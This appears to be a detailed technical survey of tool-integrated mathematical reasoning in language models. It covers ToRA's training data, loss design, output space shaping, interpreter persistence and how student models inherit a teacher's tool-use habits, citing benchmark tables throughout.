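| All | 49.7 | 47.3 | 41.5 |

"Shaping" is output space shaping, ToRA's second training stage. Gou and colleagues compare the first column with the last and attribute the whole 8.2-point difference to the rationale. But they don't say whether the code-only model had shaping, and they left it out when comparing the three formats on LLaMA-2. If the code-only model lacked shaping, it should be compared with the middle column, which would mean the rationale adds 5.8 points. Across the four model sizes, this correction would reduce the effect from about 8 or 9 points to between 3.4 and 5.8.

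Rationales add at least 10 points in precalculus at every model size, with or without the correction, but make little difference in counting and probability.

Part of the precalculus gap may come from the form of the answers, many of which are matrices, vectors or angles. SymPy prints a matrix as `Matrix([[4/13, -6/13], [-6/13, 9/13]])`, while the answer key uses mathematical notation. A closing rationale can rewrite the output in the expected form, but a code-only solution relies on the grading software to match the two forms.

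### One tool call per problem

ToRA models averaged 1.02 rounds of tool use per problem. If nearly every solution included one call, only about one in fifty included a second. Long exchanges with the interpreter therefore can't explain most of the gain over programs alone.

The average covers ten test sets, most of them easy, so MATH probably needed more calls. In a sample of 100 MATH failures, 18 ended in syntax or runtime errors that the model had tried and failed to fix. But the extra calls in those 18 cases didn't produce correct answers, so they don't explain the gain either.

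A solution with one call has the form $r_1 a_1 o_1 r_2$, while a program-only solution has only $a_1$ and $o_1$. The gain must come mainly from the text before the program ($r_1$), the text after it ($r_2$), or both. Gou and colleagues removed both at once, so their scores don't show how much each contributes.

There is some evidence for each. In *MuMath-Code*, Yin, You and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 start its training solutions by analysing the question and listing relevant facts, and they report that this analysis improves performance. The four exemplars that Gou and colleagues used to prompt GPT-4 rely more on the closing text. Only one has a substantial opening rationale, and one has none, but all four end by rewriting the program's output in the required form. One closing passage also makes a mathematical correction of the same kind as rejecting a width of −8. The program returns an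 angle of $-\pi/2$, but the question requires an angle between 0 and $2\pi$, so the text adds $2\pi$ to get $3\pi/2$.

*Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* (2026) instead restricts text to a single plan at the start. The model then writes only code, each block building on earlier outputs, and the last output is the answer. This stops the model from working everything out in text and using code only to confirm it. But the code has to do all the checking, so a program for the rectangle would need a line that discards negative roots.

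### When more calls help

Prompted models alternated between text and tools before ToRA. Hu and colleagues treat ReAct, a 2022 prompting method, as the starting point. In ReAct, the model loops through a thought, an action such as a search, and an observation. This loop applies to tools in general.

GPT-4 Code Interpreter, a version of GPT-4 that could run Python, gained more from repeated calls than ToRA did on average. Zhou and colleagues tested it on MATH under different restrictions. Allowing a single block of code raised accuracy by 6.9 points compared with allowing none. Removing the limit raised it further, to 69.7%, and the model used code more often on harder problems. Since the single-block version could also reason in text, the further gain probably comes from using code repeatedly. Zhou and colleagues suggest that short pieces of code are more likely to be right and that the model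 can correct itself after an error or an implausible result.

They then added an instruction to verify the answer with code. If the check failed, the model revised its solution and checked again. Accuracy rose to 73.5%, with a gain of 8.4 points in number theory but only 0.6 in geometry. When they told the model to verify its answer in ordinary language instead, accuracy was 69.3%, slightly lower than with no verification instruction.

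The checks also helped choose among several solutions. Answers that the model marked as verified were right about 96% of the time. Zhou and colleagues sampled 16 solutions per problem and gave verified answers more weight in the vote, which raised accuracy to 84.3%. Some of that increase would have come from voting alone.

Later models often check their work this way without being told to. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that many write their longest passage of reasoning before the first tool call, then use the tool to confirm what they worked out. It also reports that the Qwen2.5 models tended to be less accurate on MATH and AIME when they had access to Python. In one example, the model's code didn't print the result, so the interpreter returned nothing.

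### Interpreters that keep variables

Suppose the first program in the rectangle problem stores its roots in a variable called `roots`. If the interpreter keeps variables between calls, the next program can be just `print(max(roots))`. If the interpreter starts fresh on each call, that program fails because `roots` no longer exists, and the model has to copy the numbers into the new program or solve the equation again.

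The model in *MathCoder* (2023) runs its code in a Jupyter Notebook, a Python environment that keeps variables from one block of code to the next. The later systems SimpleTIR and ReTool instead instruct the model to write complete scripts with all necessary imports, which would also work in an interpreter that resets between blocks.

Keeping variables also carries a risk. If the model corrects the difference between the rectangle's length and width to 4 cm but does not solve the equation again, `roots` still holds the old values, and the program prints an outdated answer without an error.

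The best measurements of the effect of keeping variables between code blocks come from tasks outside mathematics. In *I-PTC*, Mao, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested two models on simulated office and shopping tasks that often need dozens of tool calls. They compared keeping variables with resetting them in eight matched set-ups. Keeping them raised the average success rate in all eight, by 0.6 to 5.7 points, although several of these gains were within the variation between runs. In a separate test with GPT-5.4, 61% of the code blocks depended on something from an earlier block. Keeping variables would not matter for a ToRA solution with one tool call, because no later block could use them.

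It matters more when a model trains with one kind of interpreter and then has to use the other. May, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a packing task in which the model inspects items through tool calls and picks the most valuable set under a weight limit. One version learned from solutions with kept variables and the other from solutions with resets. These are their average scores on 25 test problems, as a fraction of the best possible value:

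| Training | Tested with kept variables | Tested with resets |
|---|---|---|
| Kept variables | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Resets | 0.23 | 0.51 |

Each version did better with the interpreter it had trained on. With resets, the model trained on persistent variables used 4.4 times as many tokens because it repeatedly looked for records that no longer existed and rebuilt them. These scores come from tests that allowed up to 80 tool calls in each block of code. With a limit of 25, the same model's score fell to 0.07 with resets, but only to 0.66 with persistent variables. When the limit interrupted its inspection of the items, the reset erased what it had recorded, and it started again from the beginning.

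Variable storage is not the only possible cause, because the two versions also differed in the length of their training solutions, and the prompts told the model which interpreter it had. Still, the results show that a model can learn interpreter-specific habits from example solutions.

### When the model and the interpreter disagree

In the closing rationale, a model can correct a program's wrong output, but it can also override a correct one. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, studied open models that had learned to use Python through RL. One problem was to find the squared distance from the origin to the nearest point on the curve $y = \tfrac{1}{2}x^2 - 9$. The program correctly returned 17, but the model had reached 18 in its own reasoning and answered 18.

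A language model reviewed more than 32,000 solutions. Between 40% and 60% of the wrong ones contained a conflict between the solving model's reasoning and the program's output, and in over half of these conflicts the solving model followed its own reasoning. Across four models and four test sets, at least 15% of wrong answers came after a correct program output.

These figures are probably rough. For the last one, the reviewing model had to judge whether the output was correct, not whether the solver had deliberately rejected it, so the figure could include misreadings and formatting mistakes. At least one of the systems, SimpleTIR, also uses a prompt telling the model that it may choose not to believe the result.

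Models can also rely too much on a tool. *Tools Fail* (2024) describes experiments in which a broken calculator gave models wrong results. The models tended to copy these results and make up justifications for them, even when they could have relied on their own answers. By contrast, Gou and colleagues found that when they gave GPT-4 human-written solutions as hints, it tended to copy the hints and ignore program outputs that contradicted them.

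A broken calculator gives a wrong answer to the right calculation. Python rarely does that, so in TIR a wrong output usually means that the program was wrong. The model therefore has to judge its own code, and Xu and colleagues use its confidence in that code as a guide. For a program of $n$ tokens, they take the probability $p_i$ of the most likely token at each position and compute the geometric mean:

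$$C = \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i\Big)^{1/n}$$

If $C$ is at least 0.96, software inserts a sentence in the solution telling the model to believe the output. Otherwise, it inserts one telling the model to reconsider its code or its reasoning. A single uncertain token can bring $C$ below the threshold. If a program has 20 tokens with a probability of 0.99 each, $C$ is 0.99, but if one of them drops to 0.4, $C$ falls to about 0.95.

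This raised the average accuracy of eight models over five test sets by 4.1 to 7.5 points, without further training. The four models with 7 billion parameters improved by 10 to 17 points on Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics questions, but by only 1 to 3 points on 500 problems from MATH. Accuracy fell when Xu and colleagues set the threshold so low that the model always accepted the output, or so high that it never did.

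One weakness of the method is that a model can assign high probability to every token in a program even when the program solves the wrong equation. The inserted sentence would then lead the model to accept the wrong answer.

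## Training a smaller model on a teacher's tool-use solutions

GPT-4 can learn the tool-integrated format from four exemplars, but the prompt must include them before every question. Gou and colleagues wanted smaller, open models to work the same way without exemplars, so they fine-tuned models from Meta on solutions collected from GPT-4. They call this distillation stage of ToRA's training "imitation learning".

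### From GPT-4's solutions to a training set

Existing collections of maths problems had solutions in text or in code, but none that alternated the two, so Gou and colleagues made their own:

1. Take the training questions of GSM8K and MATH, about 7,500 from each.
2. Have GPT-4 solve each question once with greedy decoding, in at most three rounds of text and code. Keep the solution if its final answer matches the answer key.
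3. For each question GPT-4 got wrong, sample ten more solutions and keep up to four correct ones.
4. Discard every solution in which a program caused an error, even if the final answer is right.

GPT-4's first attempts solved 94.4% of the GSM8K questions and 64.3% of the MATH questions. Resampling raised these rates to 98.2% and 83.1%. The resulting dataset, ToRA-Corpus, has 15,538 trajectories, split almost evenly between GSM8K and MATH.

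The choice of teacher limits which solutions the student can learn from. GPT-4 failed on about 1,270 of the MATH questions, mostly hard ones, so the student's training data has no solutions to them. The corpus covers 97.7% of the questions at MATH's easiest level and 68.0% at its hardest. By subject, coverage ranges from 96.3% in algebra to 58.9% in geometry.

Resampling partly offsets this, because the corpus has one solution for a question that GPT-4 solved on its first try and up to four for a harder one. By rough arithmetic, the MATH questions that GPT-4 first got wrong average a little over two solutions each and account for nearly 40% of the MATH trajectories.

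However, resampling also lets through more solutions that reach the right answer by accident. Suppose GPT-4 always misunderstands a question but has a 5% chance of reaching the right number anyway. One attempt would probably fail, and the question would drop out. With ten attempts, the chance of at least one accidental success is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or 40%, and the filter would pass that solution as correct. Gou and colleagues don't report how often this happened. It is probably rare for answers like 507 and more common for answers like 2.

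The rule against program errors is meant to stop the student from learning faulty steps, but it also removes every solution in which GPT-4 read an error message and repaired its code. The student therefore gets no examples of how to recover from a crash. Hu and colleagues name error recovery as one of the things that models often fail to learn from static training data.

The questions in GSM8K and MATH have short answers that a program can check. This makes the solutions easy to filter, but it also means that the corpus contains no proofs. The corpus includes only one solution for most questions, so the student usually sees a single way to solve each. Gou and colleagues worried that this would make the models inflexible, so they added output space shaping.

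### Which tokens count in the loss

In a tool-using solution, the model writes the rationales $r$ and the programs $a$ but not the outputs $o$, so the loss for ToRA covers only the first two:

$$-\sum_{q,\tau} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(r_i a_i \mid q, r_1 a_1 o_1 \dots r_{i-1} a_{i-1} o_{i-1})$$

where the last step has a rationale but no program. The outputs appear only to the right of the bar, as text the model has read. (The published formula starts from $r_2 a_2$. Taken literally, it would skip the first program, which in most solutions is the only one, so this is surely a slip in the numbering.)

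Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter*, write the same idea token by token:

$$-\frac{1}{\sum_j \delta_j} \sum_{j=1}^{J} \delta_j \log P(x_j \mid x_1, \dots, x_{j-1})$$

Here $\delta_j$ is 1 if the token belongs to the model's text or code, and 0 if it belongs to the question or to the interpreter's output. In the problem about Dan's roses, $\delta_j$ is 1 for the tokens of `print(3 * 25 * 8)` and 0 for the output `600`. It is also 1 for the closing sentence, "There are 600 thorns in total", so the student learns to read the output and use it.

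Leaving the output out makes sense because the interpreter supplies it whenever the model is in use, so the model never needs to predict it. Learning to write `600` after that line of code would also mean learning to do the multiplication, which the interpreter now does. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) adds that the student should not spend its training memorizing what tools return.

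*MathCoder* reports a test of this choice on Code Llama with 34 billion parameters. These are the average scores on five test sets, in percent:

| Outputs count in the loss | Source of outputs at test time | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | The model's own predictions | 35.1 |
| Yes | A real interpreter | 69.1 |
| No | A real interpreter | 70.2 |

The interpreter accounts for nearly all the difference. Excluding its outputs from the training loss raised the average score by only 1.1 points, and the MATH score fell from 45.9% to 45.2%. Excluding them is sensible, but this experiment gives only weak evidence that it improves accuracy.

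### How well the students did in 2023

Gou and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2 and Code Llama, a version of LLaMA-2 with extra training on code. These are their scores on MATH, in percent:

| Base model | Prompted with PAL | After imitation | After imitation and shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 7B | 16.6 | 40.2 | 44.6 |
| Code Llama 13B | 19.9 | 44.6 | 48.1 |
| Code Llama 34B | 23.9 | 47.4 | 50.8 |
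| LLaMA-2 70B | 18.3 | 47.3 | 49.7 |

The last column has the scores that people usually quote for ToRA. The 34B model's 50.8% was the first score above 50% by an open model, and it came close to the 51.8% that GPT-4 reached with PAL. That score includes the gain from the shaping stage. Imitating GPT-4 alone took the 34B model to 47.4%, double its score with PAL.

GPT-4 with PAL is also an easy baseline. GPT-4 scored 61.6% in the tool-integrated format that the student had copied, so the best student was still about 11 points behind its teacher after shaping.

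The kind of solution mattered much more than the number. Gou and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA-2 70B on about 15,000 human-written text solutions from GSM8K and MATH. It scored 14.9% on MATH, barely above its 14.4% without fine-tuning. The model scored 47.3% when fine-tuned instead on about the same number of GPT-4's tool-using solutions.

### Questions unlike the training data

A student could have learned GSM8K and MATH without learning anything more general. Gou and colleagues tested for this with datasets that contributed nothing to the training. For LLaMA-2 70B, the scores were as follows, in percent:

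| Test | Prompted, text | Prompted, PAL | Trained on human-written text | ToRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard | 36.0 | 50.0 | 39.0 | 67.2 |
| SVAMP | 73.6 | 74.6 | 64.0 | 82.7 |
| ASDiv | 76.0 | 71.9 | 71.3 | 86.8 |
| MAWPS | 92.4 | 92.8 | 84.8 | 93.8 |
| TabMWP | 57.5 | 59.5 | 53.0 | 74.0 |

Training on human-written text lowered the score on four of the five tests, while ToRA's training raised it on all of them. (These ToRA scores include shaping.)

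Most of these tests, however, closely resemble GSM8K. TabMWP is a better test of transfer because its questions are about tables. One question gives a stem-and-leaf plot of the weights that students lifted and asks how many lifted at least 28 pounds. ToRA gained 14.5 points over PAL prompting on this unfamiliar format, but GPT-4 with PAL scored 95.9%.

### One hundred failures

Gou and colleagues read 100 randomly chosen MATH solutions that ToRA had failed and sorted them by cause:

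| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Wrong reasoning or a missing condition | 38% |
| Misreading a diagram | 21% |
| Unsuitable use of a tool | 10% |
| Syntax errors that retries did not fix | 9% |
| Runtime errors that retries did not fix | 9% |
| Invented numbers or answers | 5% |
| Correct answer that the grading software rejected | 5% |
| Wrong reasoning on a problem that does not suit a program | 3% |

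The table has no row for arithmetic, which the interpreter handles. Nearly half of the failures are errors of formulation in the broad sense (38, 5 and 3 percent). In one of them, the task is to find the eighth term of the sequence 1440, 1716, 1848, whose terms are products of the corresponding terms of two arithmetic sequences. The program used two invented sequences, one starting at 1440 and rising by 36, the other starting at 16 and rising by 2. It multiplied their eighth terms correctly and returned 50,760, but the right answer is 348. The first terms of the invented sequences multiply to 23,040 instead of 1440, so checking a single term would have exposed the error.

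The diagram failures happen because MATH describes its diagrams in Asymptote, a programming language for drawing, and the model has to work out the picture from the drawing commands. GPT-4 seems to have had trouble with this too, since geometry has the lowest coverage of any subject in ToRA-Corpus.

A student that was never trained on repairs would likely leave some crashes unrepaired, as happened in 18% of the failures. But Gou and colleagues did not train a version with the repaired solutions left in, so the filter is only a possible cause. Each figure also has a margin of error of several points, because the sample was only 100.

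### Other supervised datasets

Several groups built datasets of this kind, and the later ones are far larger. *AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenMathReasoning, which NVIDIA released along with models trained on it. *Nemotron-Math* (Du, Toshniwal and colleagues, 2025) describes the successor to OpenMathReasoning.

| Dataset | Year | Solutions | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
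| ToRA-Corpus | 2023 | 16,000 | Text and code alternating |
| MathCodeInstruct (for MathCoder) | 2023 | 80,000 | Text and code alternating |
| MathInstruct (for MAmmoTH) | 2023 | 260,000 | Text only or program only |
| OpenMathInstruct-1 | 2024 | 1.8 million | Solutions using a code interpreter |
| NuminaMath | 2024 | 860,000 | Text only |
| OpenMathReasoning | 2025 | 1.7 million, plus 3.2 million in text | Text and code alternating |
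| Nemotron-Math | 2025 | 3.9 million, plus 3.6 million in text | Text and code alternating |

The three datasets from 2023 can be compared fairly directly, because each group trained LLaMA-2 70B on its own. MAmmoTH scored 41.8% on MATH with 260,000 solutions, MathCoder 45.1% with 80,000, and ToRA 47.3% with 16,000, before shaping. The models trained on more solutions therefore scored lower. The format of its solutions may explain why MAmmoTH came last, but MathCoder scored below ToRA with nearly the same format and five times as much data.

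The content of the extra data may be part of the explanation. The MathCoder team began with 49,000 GPT-4 solutions to GSM8K and MATH questions and trained a first model on them. They then showed GPT-4 one question from each set and asked it to write a new one of intermediate difficulty. The new questions had no reference answers, so the team had the first model solve each one three times and kept the solutions only if all three answers agreed. *MathCoder* reports that adding this material raised a 34-billion-parameter model's average over five tests by 4 points, but its MATH score by only 1.2. GPT-4 had judged more than 95% of the new questions easier than those in MATH.

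*To Code or not to Code?* (2025) lists NuminaMath-72B, a 2024 model that also runs code, at 91.4% on GSM8K and 59.2% on MATH. These scores are well above ToRA's 84.3% and 49.7%, but NuminaMath-72B started from a newer base model, so the comparison does not show how much the training data contributed.

### Teaching tools to a model that already reasons

By 2025 the students were reasoning models. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a Python tool to one such model, a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, and found that it rarely used it. On BeyondAIME, a set of hard competition problems, the model averaged 0.07 tool calls per problem, and its accuracy fell from 54.3% without the tool to 50.3% with it.

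They then fine-tuned it on solutions by gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and changed the training data one step at a time. HMMT is the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, and the scores are in percent:

| Training data | HMMT 2025, with Python | BeyondAIME, with Python | BeyondAIME, text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3 | 50.3 | 54.3 |
| Tool-using solutions, random questions | 69.6 | 52.3 | not reported |
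| Tool-using solutions, selected questions | 75.0 | 53.5 | 34.1 |
| The same, mixed with text-only solutions | 78.3 | 53.0 | 49.0 |
| The same mix, without overlong solutions | 82.5 | 53.3 | not reported |

The questions were selected because the teacher solved them much more often with Python than without it. This avoids training on problems where a tool makes little difference, but it requires the teacher to attempt every candidate question many times both ways.

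The last column shows a drawback that Gou and colleagues did not measure. After training only on tool-using solutions, the student lost 20 points when it had to reason in text. It still wrote programs, made up their outputs and reasoned from those. 44% of its solutions reached the length limit. Including text-only solutions in the training data recovered most of the lost points.

Cheng and colleagues dropped solutions longer than 16,000 tokens to save computing time later, but this also raised the HMMT score by about 4 points. They suspect that the student had been copying the length of the solutions as well as their content.

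Accuracy also depends on how long the model is trained. In a 30-billion-parameter model, tool calls became frequent early in training while accuracy fell, because the model learned to call Python before it learned to do anything useful with it. Accuracy recovered with more training, then eventually levelled off or declined.

These gains are uneven. The final student scored 82.5% on HMMT, up from 68.8% for the original model reasoning in text. On BeyondAIME, it scored 53.3% with Python, slightly below the original model's 54.3% without it.

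### The best results from supervised training alone

Moshkov and colleagues had difficulty generating their first tool-using solutions. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, the reasoning models they had used as teachers for text solutions, did not alternate text and Python under any prompt the researchers tried. The researchers then used LIMO-Qwen-32B, a general model that had been fine-tuned on only a small number of long solutions and still followed instructions. It used Python on about half of the problems, but often only for trivial steps or to check a calculation it had already done.

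So they added a filter for usefulness. Another language model judged whether each block of code produced a new result or only checked an old one, and whether a few lines of text could have replaced it. Together with the usual check on the final answer and a limit of two code blocks, this cut 1.2 million solutions to 15,000. They trained QwQ-32B on those and had it write more. They then trained a 14-billion-parameter model on the new solutions and had that model write the final 1.7 million. After the first round, the usefulness filter made the results worse, so they dropped it.

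The finished models learned from these solutions and from 3.2 million in text, with no RL. A prompt switches them between the two ways of working. These are their single-attempt scores, in percent:

| Model | AIME 2025, text | AIME 2025, with Python | HMMT 2024–25, text | HMMT 2024–25, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 49.5 | 39.7 | 39.9 | 37.2 |
| 7B | 61.2 | 57.5 | 49.7 | 54.6 |
| 14B | 63.0 | 61.3 | 52.1 | 58.6 |
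| 32B | 62.5 | 64.2 | 53.0 | 59.7 |

Python made the smallest model, with 1.5B parameters, worse. With Python, 40% of its solutions reached the 32,000-token limit without an answer, compared with 2% in text. The 14B model left only 4% unfinished with Python. A majority vote over 64 solutions hides this weakness because unfinished solutions have no answer to count. With voting, the 1.5B model scored 60.7% on HMMT with Python and 53.6% in text.

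An early 14B version won the second AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize in 2025 by solving 34 of 50 unpublished problems. It had learned tool use from only the first 15,000 solutions.

Du and colleagues, who used gpt-oss-120b as the teacher, got the highest scores. ToRA's filter had dropped questions that were too hard for the teacher. Du and colleagues also removed questions that were too easy, meaning the teacher solved them in more than 80% of quick attempts, and this eliminated more than half of the pool. Their questions came from internet forums, where the posted answers are sometimes wrong or missing. When none of the teacher's 16 careful solutions agreed with the posted answer, they replaced it with the teacher's most common answer. Spot checks supported this, but if the teacher makes the same mistake most of the time, the new answer will be wrong.

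Qwen3-30B-A3B, a reasoning model with 30 billion parameters, scored 97.3% on AIME 2025 with Python after this training, and 86.4% without. With a vote over 16 solutions, it got all 30 problems right. The teacher scored 99.2% in Cheng and colleagues' tests, so the student nearly matches it on this exam, though scores this close to 100% leave little room for a gap to show. The best ToRA model, by contrast, was 11 points behind GPT-4 on MATH.

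Python helped most when the model reasoned briefly. The training data had three levels of reasoning effort. On HMMT, Python raised the score from 33.6% to 58.8% at the lowest level and from 71.4% to 81.8% at the highest.

Qwen3-30B-A3B already scored 71.7% on AIME 2025 in text before this training, so imitating gpt-oss-120b accounts for only part of the result. Nemotron-3-Nano, an NVIDIA model of similar size, is a clearer example. A checkpoint from before any RL scored 95.6% on AIME 2025 with Python and 83.8% without.

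The same checkpoint did much worse on the mathematics questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering many subjects. It scored 10.3% with Python and 11.0% without, while Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 24.7% with Python. Du and colleagues attribute the gap to Qwen3's training on forum questions from Stack Exchange, which resemble those in the exam. That can't be the main reason, because a version of Qwen3 trained without those questions still scored 22.5%.

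In all these results, "supervised only" describes the student's training. The teachers DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b learned to reason through RL, and their solutions, which the students copied, are a product of that training. Solutions in Nemotron-Math run to as many as 128,000 tokens, while GPT-4's solutions in ToRA-Corpus are much shorter, averaging about 700 characters. Imitation can now pass on nearly all of a teacher's skill at competition problems, once the teacher has acquired that skill by other means.

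## Whether imitation narrows the strategies a model uses

A student model trained on a strong teacher's solutions can come close to the teacher's score, but it may not be able to solve problems in ways the teacher didn't show it. Gou and colleagues (2023) argued that their own dataset, ToRA-Corpus, was far from containing every valid solution, so a model trained only on it would have a restricted range of outputs and be less flexible on new problems. In *MENTOR*, Choi, Song and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that students that imitate a fixed set of solutions learn the surface format without the reasoning behind it, and then do poorly on unfamiliar tasks.

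The argument has four premises:

1. Supervised fine-tuning makes the demonstrated solutions more probable.
2. The demonstrations include only a few of the valid solutions to each problem.
3. Probabilities sum to 1, so the other valid solutions become less probable.
4. The demonstrated method may not be the one that works best for the student.

Although probabilities sum to one, training on some valid solutions doesn't have to make the others less likely. If a student model solves 20% of problems, most of its probability is on wrong solutions, and training could take probability from those while every valid method gains. Whether imitation narrows the model's strategies therefore has to be measured and can't be derived from the loss formula.

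Training a model on a behaviour does not always produce that behaviour. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) reports pilot experiments in which imitating full solutions did not reliably get a small model to use tools. Tool queries made up only a small fraction of the tokens in each solution, so most of the training signal came from the surrounding text. The study was small, with 95 solutions in its final dataset, and its tools supplied outside information instead of doing calculations.

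### Three strategies and one teacher

A strategy here means what it did for Lin and Xu, a group of solutions that carry out the same algorithm. Suppose a student has three strategies for some set of problems. It can write a brute-force program that tries every case, which works 50% of the time. It can set up equations for a symbolic solver such as SymPy, which works 80% of the time, or reason in text, which works 60% of the time. If it chooses them with probabilities $p_b$, $p_s$ and $p_t$, its accuracy is

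$$0.5\,p_b + 0.8\,p_s + 0.6\,p_t$$

These are the results for an even mix and for two possible teachers, in percent:

| Student | Brute force | Solver | Text | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 63.3 |
| After imitating a brute-force teacher | 98 | 1 | 1 | 50.4 |
| After imitating a solver-using teacher | 1 | 98 | 1 | 79.5 |

Imitating the brute-force teacher lowers the student's score by 13 points, even though the student has not become worse at any of the three strategies. The score drops because the student now uses its worst strategy nearly all the time. Brute force may still be a good choice for the teacher, since a stronger model might write searches that succeed 95% of the time.

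The student that imitates the solver-using teacher is just as narrow in its strategies, but it gains 16 points. So narrowing is harmful on average only if the favoured strategy suits the student poorly.

The example also assumes fixed success rates, while real training usually raises them. If practice raised the student's success rate with brute force from 50% to just over 63%, its overall accuracy would return to its original level. ToRA's students improved by far more than that. The 34-billion-parameter model doubled its MATH score by imitating GPT-4, so any loss from reduced flexibility was small compared with the gain.

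Averages can hide the damage on particular problems. Take a problem that only the solver can handle, and suppose the solver always works on it. The chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is $1 - (1 - p_s)^k$, which gives, in percent:

| Attempts | Even mix | After imitating the brute-force teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 96.1 | 7.7 |
| 256 | 100.0 | 92.4 |

With 8 attempts, the student seems to have lost the ability to solve this problem, but with 256 most of that ability reappears. Imitation made the strategy that solves it rare without removing it, and a test needs both moderate and large values of $k$ to distinguish a rare strategy from a missing one.

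### Collecting the solutions that the teacher left out

Gou and colleagues' remedy was output space shaping, a second round of training that uses the students' own solutions:

1. Take the Code Llama models that have already imitated GPT-4, and sample 64 solutions per training question.
2. Keep the solutions with a right answer and no program errors.
3. Cut each wrong solution after some line, and have a teacher finish it from there. The teacher is the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama that has imitated GPT-4. Keep the result if the answer is now right.
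4. Pick up to four of these new solutions per question at random, add them to ToRA-Corpus, and train on the combined set.

The cutting step relies on an observation that most wrong solutions start well and go wrong partway. Suppose a student solving the rectangle problem, with an area of 40 and a length 3 more than the width, writes this program:

```python
w = symbols('w')
roots = solve(w*(w + 3) - 40, w)
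print(roots[0])
```

The output is −8, which cannot be a width. Software tries each possible cut in turn. With the cut after the second line, the equation is right and both roots are available, so the teacher only has to write a last line that selects the positive one. The repaired solution keeps the student's set-up and replaces only the part that failed.

This process produced 233,000 distinct valid solutions and another 69,000 corrected ones. The final training set also happened to have 69,000 solutions, about 16,000 from ToRA-Corpus and the rest new. The new solutions averaged about three and a half per question and were less than a fifth of what Gou and colleagues had collected.

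The 233,000 valid solutions cover at most about 15,000 questions, an average of more than 15 each, while ToRA-Corpus usually has one per question. This strongly supports the premise that the demonstrations leave out most valid solutions. It is weaker evidence about strategies, because two programs can differ only in their variable names.

The same figure weakens the argument's conclusion, because all of these solutions came from models that had already imitated GPT-4. If imitation had confined them to the solutions in ToRA-Corpus, they could not have produced 15 different correct ones for the average question. Gou and colleagues also note that many samples were duplicates, but they don't report how common duplicates were before imitation.

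### What the higher scores show

Shaping raised the MATH score of every model, by 4.4 points for the smallest Code Llama and by 2.4 for LLaMA-2 70B. In a separate comparison on the Code Llama models, adding only the sampled solutions gave an average gain of 2.7 points. Adding corrected solutions as well raised the gain to as much as 4.5 points, with the same limit of four new solutions per question.

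These scores show that the extra training helped, but not that the models became more varied, because every score comes from greedy decoding, which produces one solution per question. A model could score higher under greedy decoding while its sampled solutions became more alike. Measuring variety would require comparing pass@k, or the number of different methods among many samples, before and after shaping.

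There are also several other explanations for the gain:

- The training set more than quadrupled in size. Gou and colleagues did not train a model on 69,000 solutions by GPT-4 for comparison.
- The new solutions came from models like the student, so they may have been easier to learn from. This can't be all of it, since the 70B model also improved, and its new solutions came from smaller models.
- Some of the new solutions may answer questions that GPT-4 had failed, in which case they taught the student about new problems as well as new methods.

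The comparison between sampled and corrected solutions controls for the amount of data. But corrections exist only where a student made a mistake, so they probably come from harder questions. The corrected solutions also have endings written by a stronger model.

The scores by subject are weak evidence against the flexibility explanation. Counting problems can often be solved either with a formula or by listing every case, so a more flexible model should do better on them. Shaping changed the four models' scores on counting and probability by −1.7, +1.1, −0.2 and +2.3 points, while the smallest model gained about 6 points in both algebra and geometry.

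Varied data doesn't always help, either. Gou and colleagues list GSM8K scores for LLaMA-2 models that learned from text solutions. One group had human-written solutions, and the other had a larger, more varied set sampled from several models. In percent:

| Model | Human-written solutions | Varied sampled solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 41.3 | 51.2 |
| 13B | 51.1 | 55.3 |
| 70B | 69.3 | 64.8 |

The two smaller models did better with the varied solutions, and the largest did worse. The two training sets differ in size and in the questions they cover, so variety may not have caused either result.

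### Students inherit habits

There is better evidence that students copy how a teacher works, including habits that have little to do with being right. Cheng and colleagues compared two teachers with nearly equal scores, gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax-M2.7, an open model from the Chinese company MiniMax. Both had an interpreter that keeps variables between calls. Cheng and colleagues then fine-tuned the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 16,000 solutions from each teacher and tested the two students on BeyondAIME:

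| | gpt-oss-120b | MiniMax-M2.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's score on AIME 2025 | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Teacher's score on HMMT 2025 | 92.5% | 91.7% |
| Problems on which the teacher used Python | 99.7% | 66.4% |
| Average length of the teacher's code blocks, in tokens | 137 | 325 |
| Student's tool calls per problem | 29.3 | 1.2 |
| Student's tokens per solution | 37,200 | 68,300 |

The first teacher writes short pieces of code that build on earlier results, while the second writes long, self-contained programs that repeat earlier definitions. Both students started from the same model, which hardly used tools, but after training one made 24 times as many tool calls as the other.

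The student of gpt-oss-120b was also more accurate. Cheng and colleagues think that a small model can write a short snippet reliably but tends to make mistakes in a long program and then spend its remaining tokens debugging them. Long programs also require more planning in text. The other student averaged 68,300 tokens, which supports this explanation. That is far above its teacher's 27,400, though the tests may differ, and close to the 80,000-token limit, so many of its solutions probably never finished.

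This is good evidence that a teacher's method may not suit the student, since the result couldn't have been predicted from the teachers' own scores. It doesn't show that either student used fewer strategies than before, because a student could make 29 tool calls on every problem and still use many different strategies.

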